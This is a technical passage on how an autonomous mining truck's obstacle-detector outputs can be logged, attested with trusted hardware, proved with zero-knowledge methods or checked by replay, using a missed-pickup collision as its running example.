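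Event triggers save space by keeping frames only around hard braking, an impact or a fault, but the detector's worst failures may cause none of these. Suppose the detector scores a parked pickup at 0.12 and the truck passes it with a metre to spare. The recorder keeps no frames because the truck didn't brake, hit anything or report a software error, although the same failure could cause a collision on another day. A year of such recordings could contain every false alarm that made the truck brake hard but none of the pickups the detector missed, so any estimate of the detector's reliability based on them would be badly distorted.

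A trigger that doesn't rely on the detector's current score would catch some of these cases. For example, a cheap distance sensor could trigger a save whenever something comes within two metres. The software could also look for sudden jumps in the score. If the pickup scores 0.12 at 40 metres and 0.95 at 8 metres, the detector probably missed it earlier, and the earlier frames are still in the ring buffer. But there will still be no images of a pickup that the detector never recognises and the truck never gets close to.

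Sampling doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the failure. If the truck keeps one frame in a thousand at random, it stores 2.6 GB a day, and people can later label those frames to estimate how often the detector is wrong. The sample is nearly useless for investigating a single event, because the chance that it includes any of the 90 frames before a collision is about 9 percent. Storing one frame every second would always capture about three of them, which might show the pickup but could miss a brief flicker in the score.

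The truck could combine these methods by keeping every record for years, every frame for a few hours, the frames around triggers for months, and a random sample of frames for as long as possible. Each record would contain the hash of its frame, so a verifier could check any surviving frame against the log. Most frames would be deleted, but the log would still show when each one was captured and what the detector output for it.

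Records can also disappear before any of these rules apply. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, other logging systems lost between 31 and 98 percent of their records under heavy load, while their own lost almost none. The tests ran on a machine with 36 logical processor cores and generated far more events than a truck would, so the percentages don't carry over to a truck. Lost records are still a risk there, because a record that the logger drops before hashing it leaves no gap in the chain. If the camera numbers every frame, gaps in the numbering will show which records are missing.

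An operator could delete an inconvenient frame and claim that it had expired, so the log also needs evidence of what was deleted. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree in which every event carries a label and each node's hash also covers a summary of the labels below it. The truck could label each frame with the shortest distance its sensor measured. When it deleted an hour of frames, it would keep the top hash for that hour and the shortest distance recorded in it. A verifier could then confirm that nothing had come within two metres during that hour, if the distance sensor was working and the software had labelled the frames correctly.

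## Prototypes that prove what a device ran

The chip that ran the detector could provide evidence that version 12 computed the truck's score of 0.12. Researchers have built prototypes in which a protected part of a chip supervises a single run of a program and then signs the result. These prototypes extend remote attestation, an older method that establishes which software is on a device.

### Remote attestation

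Suppose the mine inspectorate wants to know, during the truck's ten minutes of contact, whether version 12 is really in its memory. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, describe the usual exchange. On the truck, it would work like this:

1. The inspectorate sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
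2. A protected program on the truck reads the memory that contains the detector and condenses it into a short value, the measurement.
3. The protected program signs the measurement and the challenge with a secret key that no other software on the truck can read.
4. The inspectorate checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference, the value that an unaltered copy of version 12 would give.

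VRASED, the attestation design that the 2019 work builds on, combines the second and third steps. It derives a one-time key from the device's permanent key $K$ and the challenge $c$, then uses that key to compute a tag over the memory contents $m$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}(\mathrm{KDF}(K, c),\ m)$$

KDF is a function that derives one key from another. A new challenge gives a new key, so malware can't reuse yesterday's answer.

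A correct answer at 06:05 shows that version 12 was in memory then, but not that the truck ever ran it, that the run finished, or that 0.12 was the result. Malware could run a different detector all day and put version 12 back just before the next check. Measured boot has the same weakness because it records only what the device loaded. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to attestation on servers, where an attacker could replace a model's weights after the hardware had measured them.

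An earlier design, SMART, tried to solve the problem by jumping to the program's first instruction as soon as attestation finished. According to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, this guarantees only that the program starts. Malware could still use an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor switch to another task, and never return to the program.

### Running first and attesting afterwards

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reversed the order in a design they first called VAPE and later renamed APEX. It produces a proof of execution, a signed statement that given code ran to completion and produced a given output. APEX adds a small circuit to a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer. The circuit monitors the processor and controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, that no software can write to.

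The flag changes to 1 when the processor reaches the program's first instruction. It drops back to 0 if an interrupt occurs, if the processor leaves the program anywhere except at its last instruction, or if anything else alters the program or its output before attestation is complete. After that, only a new run from the beginning can set it to 1 again. The attestation then covers the program $P$, its output $O$ and a block of data $D$ that includes the flag:

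$$t = \mathrm{MAC}(\mathrm{KDF}(K, c),\ P,\ O,\ D)$$

The verifier computes its own tag from the expected program, the reported output and a flag of 1, then compares it with the device's tag. If malware changed the output from 0.12 to 0.91 after the run, the flag would be 0 and the tags would differ. A valid tag also shows that the run took place between the challenge and the response.

The circuit needs about 2 percent more registers and 12 percent more lookup tables (the basic units of logic on a programmable chip). It doesn't slow the program down, because it runs in parallel with the processor. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a model checker, software that examines every state a design can reach, to confirm that the circuit meets its formal specification. However, their target chips run at 1 to 16 megahertz and can address about 64 kilobytes of memory, far too little for a camera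 detector. A manufacturer would also have to build the circuit into a new chip.

### A third environment on an ordinary chip

In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) produced proofs of execution for a neural network on a chip already on sale, an Arm Cortex-M33 running at 110 megahertz. The chip's TrustZone-M hardware divides it into a Secure World, which holds the keys, and a Normal World, which runs everything else and may contain malware.

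The test model, a small version of the image classifier ResNet, was too large to run entirely in the Secure World. It takes up 76 kilobytes, and the Secure World had only 64 kilobytes of working memory. Moving the inference software there would also have put a lot of complicated code next to the keys.

Kiri and colleagues therefore created a third environment, Shangri-La, inside the Normal World's memory. Between runs, the Secure World locks this memory so that no other software can change the program or model. To start a run, it turns off interrupts, unlocks the memory and calls the program at a fixed entry point. The chip has one processor core, so nothing else can run until the program finishes. The Secure World then erases the program's temporary data, locks the memory again and signs the proof. The program never has access to the keys.

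The program includes the sensor driver as well as the inference software, so it reads the input directly from the hardware and scores it in the same uninterrupted run. On the truck, the proof would cover these fields:

| Signed field | Content on the truck | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Camera driver, preprocessing, inference software | Where the input came from and how the truck processed it |
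| Model identifier | The file for version 12 | Which model ran |
| Run number | A counter that only goes up | Order of the runs, and possibly gaps |
| Public settings | Camera resolution, for example | How the program was set up |
| Output | 0.12 | The score that the program returned |
| Owner's public key | The manufacturer's key | Who authorised this installation |

This is strong evidence for the first of the six claims, that the model named in the record is the one that ran, but weaker evidence for the others. Each run number must be higher than the last but can skip values, so a gap reveals a missing record only if the truck always raises the number by one. The proof contains no clock time, and it ends when the program returns its score, so it doesn't show what the brake controller received. If an overheated chip corrupted the calculation, the Secure World would sign the wrong score,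 because it doesn't repeat the calculation.

The design reduced the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The smaller figure counts the four functions that Kiri and colleagues added to the Secure World, but a verifier must also trust the existing firmware beneath them. More importantly, the score is right only if the inference software works properly, and Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a correct inference if that software has a vulnerability. Such a vulnerability wouldn't expose the signing key, though, so one bad detector wouldn't discredit the device's other proofs.

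They also tried several attacks, including reading the protected part of the model, overwriting the program and reusing an old request, and the board blocked them all. They tested each type of attack once, which shows that the protections work as intended but is weak evidence that nobody could get around them. Formal verification would be better evidence, and it's realistic for 1,523 lines of code.

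### The cost of a signature

Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with the same software running unprotected in the Normal World, because the Secure World version didn't fit on the board. Over 100 runs on a test image read from the board's storage, inference took an average of 1,161.76 milliseconds with VECODI and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of 0.07 percent. In a test with a camera, the averages over ten runs were 1,428.42 and 1,427.57 milliseconds.

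The 0.07 percent figure excludes the signature, which takes another 230.38 milliseconds. Excluding it is fair when the alternative design would also need a signature. But for a manufacturer that currently signs nothing, each run would take about a fifth longer.

For a fast detector, the signature would take much longer than the inference. The truck has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and a 230-millisecond signature takes as long as seven frames. The truck therefore has to sign records in batches. If a frame arrives every $T$ milliseconds, an inference takes $t$ and a signature takes $s$, then a single processor can keep up with batches of $n$ records only if

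$$nt + s \le nT, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{s}{T - t}.$$

With an inference time of 25 milliseconds, $n$ must be at least 28, so one signature a second, covering 30 records, would be enough. The processor still couldn't score frames while signing, so some scores would arrive late every second unless a separate circuit made the signatures.

The Secure World can collect the hashes of the records in a Merkle tree and sign the root. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a protected environment that uses one signed root to cover the results of four parties. On the truck, the hashes would have to stay in protected memory until the Secure World signed them, or malware could replace them. If an impact cut the power, the last second or so of records would remain unsigned.

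Kiri and colleagues suggest another kind of batch, in which the program collects several sensor readings, scores them together and receives one proof for all the scores. That could suit a device that only reports measurements, but not one that controls brakes. In a batch of 30 frames, the first frame would wait a second for its score, while the truck travelled 10 metres.

A secret key shared between the device and the verifier would reduce the computation needed. However, anyone who can check such a proof can also forge one, so verifiers who distrust each other can't share the key. Kiri and colleagues therefore propose that the model provider check proofs for everyone else. After a collision at the mine, only the manufacturer could then check the evidence, including any evidence against it.

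### Interrupts in real-time control

VECODI disables interrupts for the entire inference, which took more than a second on the test board. This needn't delay the truck's brakes, because they have their own controller. But many small devices use one processor for everything, so the inference could delay their urgent tasks.

Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2022), in *ASAP*, give the example of a syringe pump. Its processor starts an injection, sets a timer according to the dose and sleeps. When the timer runs out, it interrupts the processor, which stops the injection. Under APEX, that interrupt would invalidate the proof. The processor could stay awake and count down instead, but this would drain the battery, and the pump couldn't respond if the patient pressed the cancel button.

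ASAP allows selected interrupts by placing the code that handles them inside the program's protected memory region. If the timer runs out or the patient presses the button, the processor stays within that region and the flag stays at 1. Any other interrupt takes the processor outside the region and sets the flag to 0. Malware might change the table that links each interrupt to the code that handles it, so any write to the table also sets the flag to 0, and the attestation covers the table's contents.

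In a prototype on a programmable chip, ASAP added no running time and used 24 fewer lookup tables and three fewer registers than APEX, partly because it no longer had to monitor the interrupt signal. If an unexpected interrupt arrives, the device handles it and loses only the proof, which is the right priority for a medical pump.

Kiri and colleagues mention ASAP as a possible extension of VECODI. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PEARTS, another approach, for ordinary TrustZone-M chips. PEARTS lets an unmodified real-time operating system switch between tasks during a proof, while protected code checks for interference. A combination of PEARTS and VECODI would probably suit safety-critical devices better than VECODI alone, but it would need testing with a real model and real deadlines.

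### A signed request for every run

With VECODI, the manufacturer authorises a customer to run the model a limited number of times, which makes it harder to copy the model by collecting large numbers of its outputs. Each run then requires a request signed by the customer with a new run number, so the truck's detector would need 2.6 million signed requests a day.

The customer could keep its signing key on the truck and produce the requests there. This would work offline, but malware might use the key to request extra runs, though it couldn't forge their results. The requests would also no longer come from outside the truck, so they wouldn't help establish when a run took place.

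The customer could also sign requests in advance. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that controls access to a device's sensors with one-time permissions. The controller can issue these permissions in batches, which the paper suggests for sensors that take readings at regular intervals. The same approach could work for VECODI, because its run numbers are predictable. At 64 bytes each, a day's signatures would be 166 megabytes, but the truck can download only 75 megabytes a day. If one request covered a batch of 30 runs, the day's signatures would fit into 5.5 megabytes. A request signed in advance shows only that the run took place after the customer signed it, because someone could save a request from the morning and use it in the evening.

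The limit on runs also creates a safety problem. In one of Kiri and colleagues' tests, the board correctly refused a request because the customer had used up its allowance. On the truck, a refusal would switch off obstacle detection. A truck that can't reach the workshop for three days should keep running its detector and mark the later records as unproven.

### A proof without the camera frame

VECODI's proof covers the score but not the camera frame. The program reads the frame inside the protected environment, and the verifier never needs to see it. This protects the privacy of anyone in front of the camera but limits the proof's use in an investigation. After the collision, investigators would know that version 12 had returned 0.12 for some frame, but not whether it showed the pickup, mud or an empty road. They also couldn't rerun the model on it.

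A manufacturer could fix part of this by having the program return a hash of the frame along with the score, since the proof covers the program's entire output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* takes a similar approach and computes the hash from the copy in protected memory, so nobody can swap the input between hashing and inference. Repeated hashes would also expose the frozen camera, because two genuine frames almost always differ slightly, even when nothing moves. A replay would still require the frame itself, which the truck could store encrypted.

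### Certificates from a security chip

Vinjam and Narukulla propose certificates in which a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), signs hashes of the query, response and model. Each certificate also links to the previous one in a hash chain.

An auditor would check the chip's certificate and signature, the software measurements, and the hashes of the model and response. None of these checks proves that the model produced the response. The approved software could contain a bug that pairs one model's hash with another model's response, and the TPM would still sign the record. Malware that took over the software after start-up could do the same without changing the measurements. VECODI offers stronger evidence because the Secure World controls the run it signs for.

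*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a similar link between an outcome and a TPM's signature. The check correctly rejected both a forged outcome and an old signature presented in reply to a new challenge. The paper concludes that the signature ties an outcome to a particular software state but doesn't prove that the outcome is the model's unique output for that input. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, so its results don't cover attacks on a real chip or how long one would take to sign.

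A TPM is also expensive for a simple sensor. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the cheapest one cost about ten times as much as the microcontroller they wanted to protect. The cost would matter less on a haul truck, because its detector needs a much larger computer anyway.

There is little evidence about proofs of execution on computers of that size. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system for Intel servers that checks most memory writes and some function calls while a model runs. It multiplied the average time per request by 1.07 for decision trees and by 2.13 for simple neural networks. If an inference on the truck already took 25 of the available 33 milliseconds, doubling its inference time would exceed the limit.

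Commercial services also lag behind the research. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon offer protected computing environments to cloud customers, but not through their main services for running AI models. The paper still expects providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. That forecast concerns data centres, where the operator can replace a server much more easily than a mine can replace the computer in a truck.

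### The limits of trusted hardware

All these proofs depend on a secret key staying inside a chip, but people with an interest in the outcome may have physical access to that chip for years. VECODI and APEX both exclude physical attacks from their security claims. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviewed 71 works and concluded that isolation makes attacks harder, though many studies have found ways around it. Giving each truck its own key would at least limit the damage from a stolen key to one truck. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip keeping a secret, but they require much more computation.

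A flaw in the trusted code can undermine old proofs as well as new ones. If researchers discover in 2028 that the Secure World's firmware let malware request false signatures, a proof from 2026 becomes doubtful even though its signature is still valid. The log should therefore record the firmware version, and an outside party should hold dated commitments to the proofs. Proofs committed before anyone could plausibly have known about the flaw would be more credible than later ones.

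Trusted hardware also can't detect whether a sensor's input has been faked. In VECODI's camera test, the images reached the board through a serial connection. The proof covers the code that read that connection, but not the scene in front of the camera or whether the expected camera was connected. A camera that signed its own frames would help confirm which camera sent them, but it would still sign frames of a photograph of an empty road placed in front of it.

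VECODI also assumes that the model provider is honest. Kiri and colleagues reason that a provider can already choose the model, so it gains nothing by forging a result. That makes sense when the main threat is a customer stealing the model, but after a collision the manufacturer has a strong reason to want a different score. As with signed logs, the chip should therefore generate the signing key itself, so that the manufacturer has no copy, and the chip maker should certify that key.

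Even then, anyone with a working truck and permission to run the model could park a pickup in front of the truck after the collision and obtain a genuine proof for 0.91, with the correct program, model and signature. To show that this run came after the collision, investigators would need the truck's earlier run numbers from a log that an outside party had already anchored.

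## Mathematical proofs that an output came from a given model

A mathematical proof can show that version 12 turns a particular frame into a score of 0.12, and the proof holds even if someone extracts the secret stored in the truck's chip. The verifier checks the arithmetic with random tests that a false result almost never passes. Investigators could also check the score by rerunning the model, but they would need its weights, which manufacturers usually keep secret.

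### Freivalds' test

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking such a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a computer claims that $AB = C$ for

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be $3\times6+4\times8=50$. Freivalds' test detects such errors without computing $AB$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$.

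With $r=(1,1)$, $Br$ is $(11,15)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(41,93)$, but $Cr$ is $(41,94)$, so $C$ must be wrong. With $r=(1,0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both $(19,43)$, and the test misses the error because the zero in $r$ cancels the second column of $C$, which contains the error.

If every entry of $r$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a false $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2. With $k$ independent vectors, the probability is at most $2^{-k}$, so 20 vectors reduce it to about one in a million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and the entries of $r$ can take all $p$ values, a false $C$ passes a single test with probability at most $1/p$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes three million.

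The test saves work only when both factors are large matrices. If $B$ is a single column, computing $AB$ takes no longer than checking it. Image detectors can benefit because they apply the same weights to thousands of patches in each frame.

The prover, the party that computes $C$ and makes the proof, must not know $r$ beforehand. If it knew that the verifier would use $(1,0)$, it could put any numbers in the second column. The prover therefore commits to $C$ before the verifier picks $r$. A truck without a connection can instead derive $r$ from a hash of $C$, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A cheating prover can then try millions of false matrices in private until one passes, so a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false matrix is too high. Proof systems therefore choose their random numbers from far larger sets.

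### Checking a whole network layer by layer

To apply Freivalds' test to a whole network, the verifier would need the weights and every intermediate result. With the sum-check protocol, the verifier needs less data. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for language models, but the protocol also works on the small matrices above.

The entry 50 is a sum of two products. Let $a(x)=3+x$ and $b(x)=6+2x$, so that $x=0$ gives the first pair of factors, 3 and 6, and $x=1$ gives the second, 4 and 8. The entry is then $f(0)+f(1)$, where

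$$f(x)=a(x)\,b(x)=18+12x+2x^2.$$

An honest prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier confirms that $18+32=50$. A prover who claims 51 has to send a different one, such as $g(x)=18+13x+2x^2$, which passes the first check because $18+33=51$. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, compares $g(5)=133$ with $a(5)\,b(5)=8\times16=128$, and rejects the claim because the values differ. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most $2/p$.

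A sum of 1,024 products takes ten such rounds, each halving the number of terms. At the end, the verifier still needs the values of $a$ and $b$ at a random point, and calculating them from scratch would take a lot of computation. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids this by treating the value from the previous layer as a new claim and running sum-check on it. This repeats layer by layer from the output back to the input, which the verifier knows. For the weights, the prover opens a commitment it published earlier.

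SafetyNets, an early system for neural networks, used this approach for matrix multiplication and polynomial activation functions. Activation functions are the simple non-linear steps between layers. In 2022, *TinyMLOps* cited an overhead of about 5 percent for small networks that recognise handwritten digits or speech, but described the overhead for large models as extremely high.

Language models also contain steps that aren't polynomials, such as division by a square root. Liang and colleagues leave these steps out of their proof and take the results as given, so the proof wouldn't reveal an error in one of them.

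### Hiding the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the manufacturer prove that its model produced the score without disclosing the weights $W$. It proves a statement of the form "I know weights $W$ that match the commitment $c_W$, and the network with these weights gives $y$ on input $x$." The manufacturer publishes $c_W$ when it releases the model. Like the truck's commitments to its log, $c_W$ conceals the data and rules out later changes. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) calls these properties hiding and binding.

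The commitment also has to let the prover open one value at a random point while keeping the rest secret. The prover mixes random numbers into its messages so that they don't reveal the weights either. Many systems compress the result into a proof of a few kilobytes.

The proof has to represent each multiplication as equations, called constraints, and designers try to limit their number. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a test related to Freivalds' that checks a whole matrix product with one equation. It multiplies the entries of $C$ by successive powers of a random number $z$ and adds the results. With $z=2$, the correct product gives $19+2\times22+4\times43+8\times50=635$, while the false $C$ gives 643. The prover can compute 635 from the factors alone, as $13\times17+18\times23$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this method cuts the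 number of constraints from about a billion to about two million.

### Rounding and activation functions

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so engineers have to rewrite the network in integers. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, explain why rounding then becomes expensive. On the truck, suppose the integer 256 stands for 1. Multiplying two scaled numbers gives a result on a scale of $256^2$, where a score of 0.12 is 7,864. The network has to divide by 256 and round to get back to the original scale, but modular arithmetic has no such operation. The prover therefore supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $s$ and proves that

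$$7{,}864 = 256q + s, \qquad 0 \le s < 256.$$

The correct values are $q=30$ and $s=184$, and 30/256 is about 0.12. But $q=232$ and $s=-51{,}528$ also satisfy the equation, and 232/256 is about 0.91. Only the limit on $s$ prevents the prover from turning a miss into a detection. Every rounding step therefore needs a range check, and a network may have millions of such steps.

Activation functions cause a similar problem. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, but numbers modulo a prime have no natural sign. The usual solution is a table of all permitted input-output pairs. The prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. The computation this takes grows with the size of the table and the number of lookups.

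Common tools add a full set of checks, or constraints, to every operation, even if a neighbouring check already covers the same number. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that removes these duplicates without making forgery any easier. It cut the number of constraints by 25.5 percent on average and proving time by 33.4 percent.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe further computing and memory demands in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Many proof systems use 256-bit numbers, and a processor built for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic needs many steps to multiply two of them. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

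### Proofs made on a phone

*Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov et al., 2025) avoids much of this overhead by making the weights public and building them into the equations as constants, since multiplying by a constant adds no constraints. In the paper's example, a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs needs about 3,700 constraints instead of about 200,000. The proof can still hide the input, but the manufacturer has to publish its model.

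They generated proofs for five image classifiers on an iPhone 14 Pro, whose chip is comparable to those in some edge devices. The table gives proving time and memory use on the phone, along with proof sizes and verification times from their server tests of the same networks.

| Network | Constraints | Proving time | Memory | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 2 million weights | 0.25 million | 2.8 s | 230 MB | 0.88 KB | 0.010 s |
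| LeNet5 | 0.26 million | 3.6 s | 145 MB | 0.88 KB | 0.010 s |
| VGG11, reduced | 0.73 million | 7.7 s | 465 MB | 0.88 KB | 0.020 s |
| ResNet18 | 1.16 million | 13.6 s | 700 MB | 0.88 KB | 0.015 s |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.78 million | 23.0 s | 1,700 MB | 0.88 KB | 0.018 s |

These are the developers' own measurements, and at least the MobileNetV2 test used images of only 28 by 28 pixels. A detector for a full camera frame would have many more activations, so each proof would take longer. Even at 13.6 seconds per proof, a phone running continuously could prove only about one in 400 of the truck's frames.

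The prover also needs a file called a proving key, which is 1 GB for ResNet18. At 75 MB a day, the truck would need two weeks to download it. Because the weights are part of the equations, every new model version needs a new key. Creating the key involves secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps a copy of them can forge proofs, so the manufacturer shouldn't create the key alone.

There seems to be only one other phone result available, and it is much slower. *ZK-APEX* (2025) reports that an iPhone 14 Pro Max took a few hours to prove a change to one block of an image model. The change made the model forget selected data, so this wasn't a proof of inference. Nobody seems to have published a proof of inference made on a microcontroller.

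### Proofs made on servers

The next table shows results from servers. Zakharov and colleagues measured the ResNet18 proofs, and Xia and colleagues measured the others. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Proof system | Proving time | Memory | Proof size | Verification time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, public weights | Bionetta | 14.1 s | 0.75 GB | 0.88 KB | 0.015 s | 16-thread CPU |
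| ResNet18 | ZKML | 28 min | 52 GB | 6.7 KB | 0.023 s | 16-thread CPU |
| ResNet18 | EZKL | 1.9 h | 104 GB | 180 KB | 25 s | 16-thread CPU |
| One language-model block | Expander with Orion | 9.3 s | 5.9 GB | 6.25 MB | 2.4 s | Server CPU |
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights, 64 tokens | DeepProve | 4.5 min | 60 GB, plus 22 GB on GPU | 12.7 MB | 2.8 s | A100 GPU, 80 GB |
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights, 1,024 tokens | DeepProve | 21 min | 260 GB, plus 24 GB on GPU | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s | A100 GPU, 80 GB |
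| One layer of LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights in full, 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 48 s | 29 GB on GPU | Not reported | Near zero | A100 GPU, 40 GB |

ResNet18 is the closest of these to the truck's detector. Its proving time ranges from 14 seconds with Bionetta to almost two hours, largely because Bionetta gives up secret weights and the flexibility to handle any network. A manufacturer that wants to keep its weights secret therefore can't count on the 14-second time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKML and EZKL as general tools that translate a network into constraints, and DeepProve as specialised for language models.

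*ZKTorch* (2025) proved outputs from every model in a standard benchmark for edge AI, including RetinaNet, an object detector that takes images of 800 by 800 pixels. This is probably the best evidence that outputs from a detector like the truck's could be proved. The benchmark's models normally run on edge devices, but the proofs came from a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory.

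Server proofs have become faster. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites an older result of 3,652 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model, on 128 virtual processors. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, zkGPT, at 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, though the hardware and probably the input length differed. They also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. If independent tests confirm that speed, most of the figures above will look very slow, but so far the only source is the vendor's blog.

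Commercial use is further off. *Beyond Training* examined four AI vendors and found that none offered proofs of inference. It concluded that the method still needs research and development.

### Commit now, prove later

A truck that is offline most of the day doesn't have to make its own proofs. It can commit to the model, frame and score immediately and let a server prove selected records later. For each frame $x$ and score $y$, the truck picks a random number $\rho$ and computes

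$$c = H(c_W,\ x,\ y,\ \rho).$$

It puts $c$ in the log's Merkle tree and sends the root to the inspectorate at the next contact. After a collision, the inspectorate names the records it wants to check. The manufacturer's server then proves that the committed model gives the committed score for each committed frame.

If the detector were the size of ResNet18, proving the 90 records from the last three seconds before the collision would take one server about 21 minutes with Bionetta or a week with EZKL. Either is acceptable in an investigation that may last months. The inspectorate could also check a random sample of records during normal operation. If 1 percent of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But it would almost certainly miss a single false record among 2.6 million.

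The server can't make a proof from a hash alone. Someone has to keep:

- the exact weights and preprocessing code for every version that ran
- the original frame, because even light image compression changes the input and its hash
- the score and the random number $\rho$
- the hashes that link the record to the anchored root.

Frames take up nearly all of this space. The truck could keep them only around triggering events, but then nobody could prove records from other times. The frames also have to reach the server. Ninety 1 MB frames slightly exceed the truck's daily download of 75 MB, so after a serious accident investigators would copy the disk.

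Hashing the frame inside the proof would add a lot of computation, because common hash functions such as SHA-256 manipulate individual bits. Designers can use a hash function made for proofs, such as Poseidon2, to reduce this. But if the inspectorate is allowed to see the frame, it can check the hash outside the proof, and the proof only has to hide the weights.

The server can recompute the network's intermediate values if the truck's arithmetic is exactly reproducible. The truck could also log a hash of each layer's output, as *NanoZK* (2026) does for language models. For a detector with 50 layers, that adds 1.6 KB a frame, or about 4 GB a day. If an overheated chip corrupted the score, these hashes would show the first layer where the truck's result differed from the server's.

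A faster method reveals only some of the intermediate values. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all the values in a run of a 7-billion-weight language model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The verifier needs 12 milliseconds and about 3.4 MB of data. In the same paper's tests, a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on an assumption about how well the values distinguish one computation from another. The paper supports this assumption with experiments.

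With any of these methods, the manufacturer can refuse to open a commitment or say it has lost the weights. An honest manufacturer may also be unable to prove a score if a hardware fault produced it or the truck ran a different model. A missing proof is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show who is at fault.

Proofs also can't prevent the collision. The brake controller needs a score within a fraction of a second, but even a fast proof takes 14 seconds, during which a truck at 36 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres. Faster proofs wouldn't correct a bad model either. If version 12 really scores the pickup at 0.12, the proof is valid and the truck still doesn't brake. Preventing the collision requires a second safeguard, such as a distance sensor that can apply the brakes by itself.

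Slow proofs are less of a problem for claims about the model itself, because the manufacturer can prove them once, before release. Zhong and colleagues show how to prove that no small change to a given input can alter a hidden model's answer. For a network with 2.9 million weights, the proof took five minutes to generate and ten seconds to verify. On the truck, such a proof could cover slight camera noise in a test picture of a pickup, but not a pickup in very different light.

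### What the proof doesn't cover

As in the face-recognition example, the prover may supply a frame that never came from the camera. VECODI's proof of execution covers the code that reads the sensor, so a manufacturer might want to combine the two methods. Committing to the frame immediately at least prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient one after the collision.

Each proof also covers only one record, so it can't reveal that others are missing. It doesn't show when the inference happened or whether the score reached the brakes either.

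Even if the frame is genuine, the model in the proof may differ from the one on the truck. *FlashProve-Next* criticises existing systems because they "prove a surrogate". Its example is FlashProve, which generates proofs for an integer version of a language model with 400 billion weights. The compiled 8-bit file on the truck may round differently from the integer model used in the server's proof.

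Zakharov and colleagues compared the outputs of their integer networks with those of the original networks on 100,000 random inputs per network. The largest relative error was about 0.5 percent at the lowest precision and 0.004 percent at the next lowest. An error of 0.5 percent would hardly matter for a score of 0.12, but it could turn 0.499 into 0.501 and so change whether the truck brakes.

The safest solution is to run the integer model on the truck and repeat the safety tests on it. Xia and colleagues call for number formats that suit both normal use and proofs, but it is still unknown whether these preserve enough accuracy. The manufacturer's signed manifest should also list the commitment $c_W$ next to the hash of the tested file. Otherwise, a valid proof might refer to weights that nobody has tested.

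Finally, the proof software can contain mistakes. If a programmer leaves out a single range check, someone could forge the score of 0.91 in the rounding example and the verifier would still accept the proof. Xue and colleagues report that missing constraints have already let attackers forge transactions in other zero-knowledge systems.

Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in the modified version of zkLLM they tested. The software rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values and incomplete weight files. But when they changed only the weights, the proof still passed, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. On the truck, software with that flaw would accept a proof from version 11 as one from version 12.

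## Checking a log by running the model again

Investigators who have version 12 can check its score without a mathematical proof by loading the file on a laboratory computer, feeding it the camera frame from 14:03:07 and seeing whether it returns 0.12. This method, replay verification, takes about as much computation as the original inference, so a laboratory could check the 90 frames before the collision in seconds. But the laboratory needs the secret weights, so the manufacturer and the investigators have to agree on who runs the replay.

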